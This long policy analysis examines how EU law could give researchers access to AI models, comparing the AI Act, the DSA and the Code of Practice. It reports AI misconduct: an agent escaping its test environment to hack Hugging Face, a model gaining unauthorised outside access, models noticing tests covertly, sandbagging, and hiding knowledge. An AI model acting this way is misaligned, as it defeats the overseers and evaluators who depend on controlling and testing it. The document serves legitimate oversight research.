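Experts have to declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. They are also subject to the EU treaties' rule on professional secrecy. Providers can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This clause cites paragraph 4 for the provider's right to object, but that right is in paragraph 5, so anyone who borrows the clause should correct the cross-reference.

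Under Article 4, the Commission finds experts through a call for expressions of interest. It can keep a standing list and appoint people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use public procurement. A researcher can therefore apply to join the list, which is the closest the AI Act comes to an application under Article 40 of the DSA. But the researcher would be offering to work on whatever the Commission wants evaluated, and the Commission might never appoint them.

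### Why these powers are not a right for researchers

A drafter could copy much of Article 2 almost word for word, replacing the Commission with vetted researchers. That would settle whether the weights count as "data" and give researchers terms that the Commission already uses with the same companies. The rest of the procedure is poorly suited to research. The Commission chooses the question, which must concern compliance or systemic risk. It has little reason to evaluate a model to settle a scientific dispute, and a second team that doubts the result has no right to repeat the evaluation.

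Article 40 obliges vetted researchers to publish, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. The experts' duty of confidentiality would also make it hard for them to publish on their own initiative. Once the Commission has opened proceedings, it may disclose information that a company considers confidential if there is an overriding interest in doing so, but it must first give the company a week to object.

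### Enforcement since August 2026

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with providers until 2 August 2026. It can now compel them, but the European Commission still describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice".

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The first requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler also writes that the AI Office has appointed a lead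 scientific adviser to support model testing.

In October the AI Office faced its first hard case, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over two incidents from the summer (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, drawing on Euronews). An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office is therefore already asking providers about external evaluation, even though it cannot give researchers a right to carry it out.

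Lawyers question whether the AI Act applies to the two incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people who told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code of Practice gives this view some support, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks during development as well as after release. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, a researcher access right with the same scope as the Act might not cover models that a company is still testing.

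Stanciuc reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. In early December it was still assessing the companies' replies, and a spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". In this case the Commission has used its power to obtain documents but has not yet demanded access to a model.

### The EU's wait for Mythos 5

In September 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to one of the most powerful AI models by negotiating with its developer, Anthropic. The model, Mythos 5, is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and Anthropic had released it to a limited number of approved partners in June. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing it after "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos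 AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic had promised ENISA access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The US government had initially barred the company from supplying the model to foreign customers but later lifted the restriction. Anthropic and the EU also spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. The access ENISA eventually received did not include the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

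Article 92 might not have gotten ENISA access any sooner. The AI Office could not use its powers until August, and they cover evaluations for compliance or systemic risk, not an agency's use of a model for its own security work. The threat of an EU fine would not have removed the US restriction either. Even if researchers had a legal right to access, the same obstacle could arise with any model that the US government considers too sensitive to share. Without that right, they are in a weaker position than ENISA, a public agency that had the Commission's support and still waited three months for a version that was no longer the newest.

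### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the closest thing to a general arrangement for outside researchers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

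Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test such a model before release. The Code defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaching conclusions free from its control. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of model evaluations and suitable security protocols. They must also protect any commercially confidential information they need to access.

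Appendix 3.4 indicates the expertise evaluation teams should have, such as a relevant PhD, a well-established evaluation method of their own or three years' work in the field. Evaluators do not have to belong to a university or other research organisation, so a commercial testing firm could qualify even though it could not become a vetted researcher under Article 40.

The same appendix explains what "adequate access" includes, as appropriate to the evaluation:

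- activations
- logits, the model's raw scores for the next fragment of text
- gradients, which indicate how a small change in each weight would affect a result
- chains of thought, the reasoning text that some models write before they answer
- the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which may answer requests that the public version refuses

Evaluators should also receive, as appropriate, the system prompt, relevant training data and past evaluation results. They need enough computing power and engineering support, and in most cases at least 20 business days. The list doesn't include the weights or fine-tuning, but the Code requires evaluators to use the best available techniques for bringing out what a model can do, and it gives fine-tuning as an example. Evaluators who need to fine-tune the model therefore have a good argument for permission.

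Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The company can provide this through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. It must also publish criteria for assessing applications, so researchers can apply with their own projects, but the company decides whom to accept. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate", so it is hard to say how many evaluators a company has to admit.

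Measure 3.5 does not repeat the list of internals in Appendix 3.4. An academic who applies after release may therefore be able to do little more than query the model, while a firm that the company chose before release could study activations and training data. The research must also concern a systemic risk under the Code, which concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The election team would probably have to argue that the model's answers amounted to harmful manipulation of voters.

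### Publication, legal protection and exemptions

Companies that sign the Code promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing under Measure 3.5 or for publishing what they find. This protection applies only if evaluators follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unlawfully access or use confidential user data, endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone.

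Under that procedure, the company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may delay or block publication for longer only if this is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The company also needs the evaluators' express permission before it trains its models on their questions or the answers. Otherwise, future versions could do well on the test because they had been trained on it. Someone who tests the same model as an ordinary customer does not have these protections under the Code.

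The 30-day limit may not protect evaluators who test a model before release, because it appears in the rules on monitoring after release. The company must include any available reports from these evaluators in its Model Report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and must leave the evaluators in control of publication. In practice, evaluators may have little control if they have signed a strict confidentiality agreement.

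The biggest exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The company needs no outside evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no materially different risk scenario and no other reason to think the risk has grown materially. The company assesses this itself and justifies its assessment to the AI Office. The exemption makes sense if the concern is new dangerous abilities. But a cheaper, less capable model may have many more users than the company's best one, and the Code would give outsiders no right to study it.

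A company can also release a model without outside testing if it cannot find qualified evaluators. It must have started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

### What companies offer on their own terms

Companies also run access programmes that do not depend on the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have offered selected researchers free API credits. The credits make large experiments affordable, but they mainly pay for queries to models that other customers can already use, and they do not entitle researchers to weights, activations, training data or other people's conversations. Some outside evaluators have had much deeper access with a company's consent, but the company could choose the evaluators and set the terms.

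### The routes compared

| Route | Who starts the request | Who decides | What the provider opens | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Researcher | Digital Services Coordinator | Non-public data from a designated service | Researcher, who must publish the results |
| DSA, Article 40(12) | Researcher | The service's provider | Publicly accessible data from a designated service | Researcher |
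| AI Act, request from the scientific panel | At least a third of the panel | Commission | Documents and information | Commission, within the confidentiality rules |
| AI Act, Article 92 evaluation | AI Office | Commission | The model, potentially including weights and employee-level access | Commission, within the confidentiality rules |
| Code of Practice, before release | Provider | Provider | The model, with internals and training data as appropriate | Evaluator, subject to confidentiality obligations |
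| Code of Practice, after release | Evaluator | Provider | The released model, its chains of thought and a version with fewer safeguards | Evaluator, normally after no more than 30 business days |
| Company programmes | Researcher | Provider | Mostly queries to released models | Researcher, subject to the company's terms |

Researchers who want to study a model on their own initiative can apply only to its provider, either under Measure 3.5 or through a company programme. The Code sets no deadline for the provider's answer and gives rejected applicants no right to reasons or an appeal. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a complaint tool, which they could use to report, for example, that a signatory turns away every qualified applicant. The AI Office could then question the company about its risk monitoring. However, the Code does not let it order the company to admit a particular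 researcher, whereas a Digital Services Coordinator can do so under Article 40(4) of the DSA.

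## Choosing which models and which research to cover

A researcher-access clause has to specify which companies owe access and which research qualifies. A drafter could copy tests for both from either the DSA or the AI Act. The DSA's tests suit services with huge audiences and the AI Act's suit the most capable models, so each law excludes models or projects that the other would include.

### Users or computing power

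The DSA's threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the AI Act's is 10^25 operations of training compute. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). The provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception.

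The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The Commission says autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. Under the annex as adopted in 2024, a model is also presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is the closest thing in either law to an audience test for models sold to other companies.

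| Model or service | Meets the DSA's user test? | Meets the AI Act's compute test? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, at least for search | Large models such as GPT-4.5 do; small ones such as o4-mini probably do not |
| Grok | Yes, as part of X | Grok-3 does, by a wide margin |
| Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | Not designated as of 31 August 2026 | Claude Opus 4 does |
| Mythos 5, for approved partners only | No | Almost certainly |
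| Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta offers for download | No | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B, which Alibaba offers for download | No | No, but it comes close |

The compute results rely on estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, whose list runs to about mid-2025. The list has no figure for Mythos 5, but its rough estimate for Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, is already fifteen times the threshold. The entry for Claude follows from The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

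If a company uses a small model to answer most everyday questions in a product like ChatGPT, a right of access based on training compute would let researchers study the company's flagship model but not the one most people use.

Both tests also depend on figures that companies supply about themselves. Outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's benchmark scores, but when Epoch AI checked this method against models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urged the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims. Researchers should not have to prove a model's compute to apply. Article 52 requires the Commission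 to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection, and a clause could bind the provider of every model on it.

### How many companies that would be

The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* had assumed there would be 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the compute threshold "may soon fail to capture only the most advanced models", because hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) supports the warning. It counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

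For an access right, however, the number of companies matters more than the number of models, because a company can handle applications for all its models through one office. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, which is still within the chairs' range. Some of the twelve may not sell in the EU. The number of developers will grow as computing gets cheaper, but probably more slowly than the number of models.

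The threshold may change. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can raise it on its own through a delegated act. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed itself by April 2026, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

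A higher threshold makes sense for duties such as extensive risk assessment, which the chairs wanted to reserve for the most advanced models, but it would be a poor reason to end researchers' access. Of the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 would stay above the threshold if the Commission raised it to 10^26. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 would fall below it. A clause that refers to "models with systemic risk" would cover fewer models each time the threshold rose, so the drafter should consider writing 10^25 into the clause.

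Even a fixed threshold would not cover every powerful model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating the computing power that models use when they answer, cites four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold for training computing power. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand a model, or give a model more computing power for each answer. The AI Act's threshold does not count the computing power used for answers.

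The drafter could instead cover every general-purpose model. The Commission's working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models above 10^23 in May 2025, though not all generate language. Covering every general-purpose model would require many small developers to provide staff and secure systems for researchers who might never apply.

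Combining the tests would be better. The clause could bind providers of models above 10^25 operations and let the Commission add others based on their reach, using the user criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has already studied reach as a criterion for systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But the Commission put off work on the systemic-risk criteria in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the clause relied on designation alone, the Commission could therefore take a long time to add the first model.

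### Models that anyone can download

Researchers who can afford the computers to run Llama 3.1 405B can already study its internals without a new right of access, because they can download the weights. They still cannot see Meta's training data, its unpublished test results, or the conversations people have with the model on other companies' machines.

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk. Copying this exemption into the researcher access rules would reward companies for publishing weights, which helps far more researchers than any application procedure could. But it would also keep researchers from the training data, which they may need to work out where a dangerous ability in an open model came from. A more precise rule would oblige these providers to give researchers access only to what they have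 not already published.

Usage records need a separate rule because the model's provider often does not have them. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and runs a chatbot on it will seldom count as the provider of a model with systemic risk. According to Pinsent Masons, it is presumed to be one only if its modification uses more than a third of 10^25 operations, and the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large. The company would therefore have to give researchers its conversation records only if the clause also covered services built on other companies' models. A test based on the number of users is right for those services, but 45 million is a high threshold for a companion chatbot, which may have few but very attached users.

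### Models that never leave the company

An audience test cannot cover a model that only its developer's staff use. The Hugging Face break-in made this gap more obvious. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

It is less clear whether the AI Act covers such a model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, exempts models used for research before they reach the market. However, according to the Commission's explanation of recital 97, a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt only if the model does not affect people's rights and has no systemic risk. On that reading, a very powerful model that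 staff rely on for everyday work could count as being on the market even if it had no customers. Andrš warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. A recital cannot override the Act's articles, though, and a provider could argue that its staff were still doing research.

A new clause should avoid this dispute. It could cover a model once staff use it for work other than developing and testing that model. Companies would object that outsiders might learn about products months before release, and that an internal version may change before an application for access is decided. A compromise would be to give access to an internal model only after a serious incident, which providers of systemic-risk models already have to report. That would be easier to defend politically, but researchers could then only help explain what had gone wrong and could not warn of it beforehand.

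### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but they mean different things by it. The DSA does not define it. Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Data Standoff*, describe the four groups of risks in Article 34(1) as examples rather than a complete list:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and media pluralism
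- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk, and the Code's safety chapter divides that definition into three essential conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the value chain (the companies and products that build on a model). High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*.

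The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks, drawing on a longer list of examples that includes public mental health, non-discrimination, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material. But a risk on the longer list counts only if it meets the three conditions.

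*AI Act and DSA* (Karathanasis, 2025) attributes the difference to the source of the risk. Under the DSA, risk arises from how a large service operates and is used, while under the AI Act it arises from a model's capabilities, before anyone has built a product. The same harm can therefore lead to different research. For an election, for example, a DSA project would measure whether a chatbot gave voters wrong information, while an AI Act project would test whether a new model can change voters' minds on a scale that earlier models could not.

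What is covered depends largely on how strictly an authority reads "specific to". On a strict reading, a harm that a much weaker model could cause just as well is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects. The Code's chairs wanted the Commission to adopt this reading in its enforcement priorities. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), also describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models. In its questions and answers, however, the Commission says that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. A researcher seeking access or a company wanting to refuse it could cite either statement.

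### Five projects under both definitions

The table assumes that a suitable company already owes access and considers only the purpose of the research.

| Project | DSA, Article 34(1) | AI Act, Article 3(65), and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Do a chatbot's answers favour some political parties? | Admitted as a risk to civic discourse and elections | Doubtful, unless the bias amounts to manipulation on a large scale |
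| Does a chatbot harm minors who confide in it? | Admitted, since effects on minors and mental well-being are listed | Doubtful, because less capable chatbots can do the same harm |
| Does hiring advice disadvantage some applicants? | Admitted as a risk to fundamental rights, if a covered service gives the advice | Doubtful, because the bias is not specific to advanced models |
| How much does a model help someone carry out a cyberattack? | Arguable, as a risk to public security from the service | Admitted, since cyber offence is a specified risk |
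| Does a model pursue objectives that it conceals from its developers? | Doubtful, unless the team can link them to a harm to users or society | Admitted as a possible loss of control |

The project on hiring shows how much the AI Act's wording can exclude. Suppose a team submits thousands of pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and finds that a model ranks those with foreign names lower. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk and includes non-discrimination among its examples. But an older model might show the same or worse bias, and the project would then fail on the strict reading. The team could reply that employers would trust only the most capable models with a whole recruitment process, so the harm at scale does depend on capability. That argument is reasonable, but the team would have to win it before seeing any evidence.

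Research on concealed objectives poses the opposite problem for the DSA, because its results could matter greatly for safety while having no measurable effect yet on the users of any service. Researchers might train a model to pursue a hidden aim and check whether they can detect it from the model's activations, or they might look for signs of such an aim in a model already on sale. Karathanasis names misalignment, a mismatch between a model's behaviour and what people intend, among the risks that the DSA does not fully address.

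Cyberattacks fall in between. Under the DSA, a team could study whether ChatGPT gives users working attack code, because that is a risk of the service. The team would struggle to justify testing the model without its safeguards, since the public never uses that version, but that test is needed to learn how much of the protection depends on the safeguards.

### A narrow purpose test or a broad one

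A narrow test might admit only research on the Code's four specified risks. The vetting authority could then recruit experts in four fields, companies could predict what they would have to prepare, and the most sensitive access would go to research on the gravest dangers. A narrow test would also limit the conflict with trade secrets, which a court would weigh against the public interest in the research, and it would avoid vague categories. Karathanasis criticises terms such as "civic discourse" because companies respond to the uncertainty with exhaustive risk assessments, which small firms can least afford.

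The vagueness also causes problems for researchers. Goanta and colleagues note that a study of algorithms that amplify hate speech could fall under any of the DSA's four groups. So could their main case, the alleged manipulation of TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election, which involved hidden advertising, hate speech and conspiracy theories. Few serious projects would fall outside groups this broad, but applicants have to decide how to present their projects. Goanta and colleagues add that the outcome may depend on how well an application fits the coordinator's own interests.

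The case for a broad test is nevertheless stronger for AI models. Under the AI Act's definition, applicants would have to show that a risk is specific to the most advanced models, which they often cannot do until they have compared several models using internal access. A narrow test would also exclude discrimination and harm to minors, which already affect people, in favour of dangers that governments and specialist evaluators are also studying. If the clause keeps Article 40's necessity condition, it would still limit excessive requests under a broad test. A team studying hiring advice, for example, would have to explain why ordinary queries were not enough before it got anything more sensitive.

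The test should not extend to all scientific research. That would include basic work on how models store facts or learn grammar, which is valuable, but it is hard to justify compelling a company to provide access for it. Article 40(4) already allows research that contributes to "understanding" systemic risks, which should be enough to cover basic work with a plausible link to a harm.

The clause could therefore admit research on the harms in Article 34(1) of the DSA where a model or its use contributes to them, on the Code's four specified risks, and on whether a provider's countermeasures work. It should list these harms in full and avoid the term "systemic risk". If the clause became part of the AI Act and used that term, Article 3(65) would define it, and three of the five projects in the table could fail to qualify under a definition written for a different purpose.

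## Choosing what to open: conversation records, queries, weights, activations or fine-tuning

A clause also has to specify what the companies it covers must open to researchers. For a platform, this is mostly records of what happened to people. A model doesn't contain such records, so researchers who want to find out how it behaves have to run it, look inside it while it runs, or alter it and run it again.

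The chatbot built on the model does generate records, but researchers can learn different things from them than from experiments. In the election study, the team could use conversation records to count the voters who received a wrong polling date, but not to find out whether those voters would have received the right date if they had asked in another language. The team could find that out by querying the model, though not how many voters had asked.

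*Structured Access for Third Party Research*, based on interviews with AI researchers and a review of published safety research, found that poor access often limits research and that the access researchers need varies greatly by field. A clause that gave everyone the same access would give some teams too little and others more than they could justify.

### Conversation records

With conversation records, researchers can measure how people use a chatbot, how often they get bad answers and how conversations develop over many turns. Querying the model cannot replace these records, because researchers would have to make up the users' messages themselves.

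So far, outsiders have mostly depended on people who choose to share their conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes two large public collections. WildChat contains a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains about as many with 25 models, but little information about the users. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under EU data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets, so the public collections may underrepresent long conversations.

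Long conversations matter for research on harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. The study describes severe cases in detail but cannot show how common they are, because the researchers recruited people who had come to harm.

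A provider can measure how often conversations could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) did this for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, using software that rated and grouped the conversations and produced summaries. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, as Moore and colleagues could.

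Vetted researchers would gain most from a large random sample in which a code links conversations by the same user. They would also need the settings behind each conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 donated transcripts and could use only 145. The transcripts did not include the settings that users or platforms had created, so the study could not separate the effect of Character.AI's design from that of the characters its users had written.

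The provider already stores many conversation records, so its main expense is extracting them and removing personal details. Protecting the privacy of users who never agreed to take part in the research is harder.

Conversation records rarely show why something happened. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, particularly after May 2025, when Anthropic released new models. They could not tell whether the models had become worse or different people had started giving feedback. A researcher who could send the same messages to the old and new models could test the first explanation.

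### Queries at research volume

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. With this access, researchers can query any model in the same way, whatever its internal design, and the answers are direct evidence of how it behaves in practice. The hiring study, which uses thousands of pairs of CVs, needs little more than black-box access.

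Researchers with query access need to send many queries. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a team has to send about 3,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. For an answer that occurs once in a million attempts, it needs about three million. Usage limits or the price may rule this out. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the cost of robust research kept some researchers out. It also found that companies, because they decide who gets into their own access programmes, could favour projects that matched their priorities or posed less of a commercial threat.

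Even a large number of queries may not be enough to detect a dangerous model. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model that behaves dangerously only in a certain context. Suppose a tester sends *m* queries and a share *ε* of inputs contains that context. If *m* × *ε* is around one or less, the tester will probably see the context at most once, and no analysis of the answers can then reliably tell a safe model from an unsafe one, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. The paper proves that probing the model's internals can overcome this limit, though in practice researchers would first need a probe that responds to the dangerous context.

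A right to query should also include access to a version of the model that stays the same throughout the study, and to a version with fewer safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, scored zero on one biology test because it refused to answer. Researchers can also find out how much protection the filters and the refusal training each provide if they can switch the filters off separately.

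Researchers also need some control over the format of the exchange. In prefilling, for example, the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact while denying knowing it. One gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective ways of exposing the secret were prefilling and a variant in which the model writes the user's side of the conversation. Standard interfaces do not offer this variant, although it requires no access to the model's internals. A clause that promised only "the ability to submit queries" might therefore exclude some of the best black-box methods.

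Queries are the easiest kind of access for the provider to offer, because it already runs a service that answers them. It still has to pay for the computing, keep old model versions running, and more closely supervise the versions with fewer safeguards.

### Token probabilities

Access to the probability of each possible next token, or fragment of text, can replace thousands of repeated queries. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to interview an applicant, and says "yes" 31 percent of the time for one name and 30 percent for another. Under standard statistical assumptions, a team would need about 33,000 answers per name to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the provider supplied the probability of "yes", the team could see the difference after one query per name. It would still need to test many CVs to show that the pattern was general. Access to probabilities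 replaces fewer queries when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

The model computes these probabilities anyway, so supplying them takes almost no extra computing, and OpenAI has offered them in the past. Providers are reluctant to share them because, as Charnock and colleagues note, outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

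### Activations and gradients

A researcher might record a model's activations on honest and dishonest statements and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The researcher can then apply the probe to new answers. Researchers can use gradients to search for dangerous inputs more efficiently than by trial and error.

The strongest argument for access to activations concerns models that behave differently when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. In 0.8 percent of cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In 6.5 percent, probes and a tool that translates activations into words found signs of the same recognition, though the model did not mention it. A researcher who could read only the reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

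Reading activations shows that a signal is present, but researchers have to alter the signal to find out whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in two models and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI did a similar experiment on the written reasoning of o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a separate condition, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they inserted such passages. An access clause should therefore permit researchers to edit reasoning and activations as well as view them.

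Apollo Research tests models for AI companies and would benefit from the access it recommends. The 6.5 percent figure also depends on how well Anthropic's tools read the model, and outsiders cannot check that without the same access.

The volume of data affects how a provider can offer activations. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

- A model has one trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file takes up 1 terabyte (TB).
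- The model has 100 layers, and each produces 16,000 values per token, stored at two bytes each. That makes 100 × 16,000 × 2 = 3.2 million bytes, or 3.2 megabytes, per token.
- A million tokens therefore produce 3.2 TB of activations, more than three times the size of the model. The text itself takes up about 4 megabytes.

The provider would have to store 9,600 TB to save all the activations for 1.5 million conversations of 2,000 tokens each, and sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about three months. The analysis therefore has to run on the machines that run the model. The researcher sends a program that applies the probe to each token and receives only the scores. Saving one layer instead of 100 would also reduce the volume, to 32 GB per million tokens, but researchers often don't know in advance which layer they need.

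The access clause should let researchers run their own programs next to the model, because a clause modelled on delivering files would suit this work poorly. The provider would have to reserve computers, adapt software that it built to serve customers quickly, and probably assign an engineer to help.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the best way to find out what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. A provider can run it on its own servers with the researcher's examples.

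In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous biological knowledge, then tried to restore that knowledge with specially designed inputs or by altering activations or weights. The most successful method reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70 to 26 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The best input attack raised accuracy only to 28 percent, but the best attack on activations or weights raised it to 66 percent. Someone who could only send queries would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Only one method kept accuracy below 50 percent under every attack, and it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

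These results are relevant even to a model that customers cannot fine-tune. In the same experiments, fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best input attack did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what a future input attack might achieve.

Fine-tuning is less useful for finding out whether a model was hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had up to 160 working hours to identify those two using queries and activations, and it classified only one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

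Yet a single correct example of the test task was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, though, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The authors also warn that abilities locked behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for reasons of its own.

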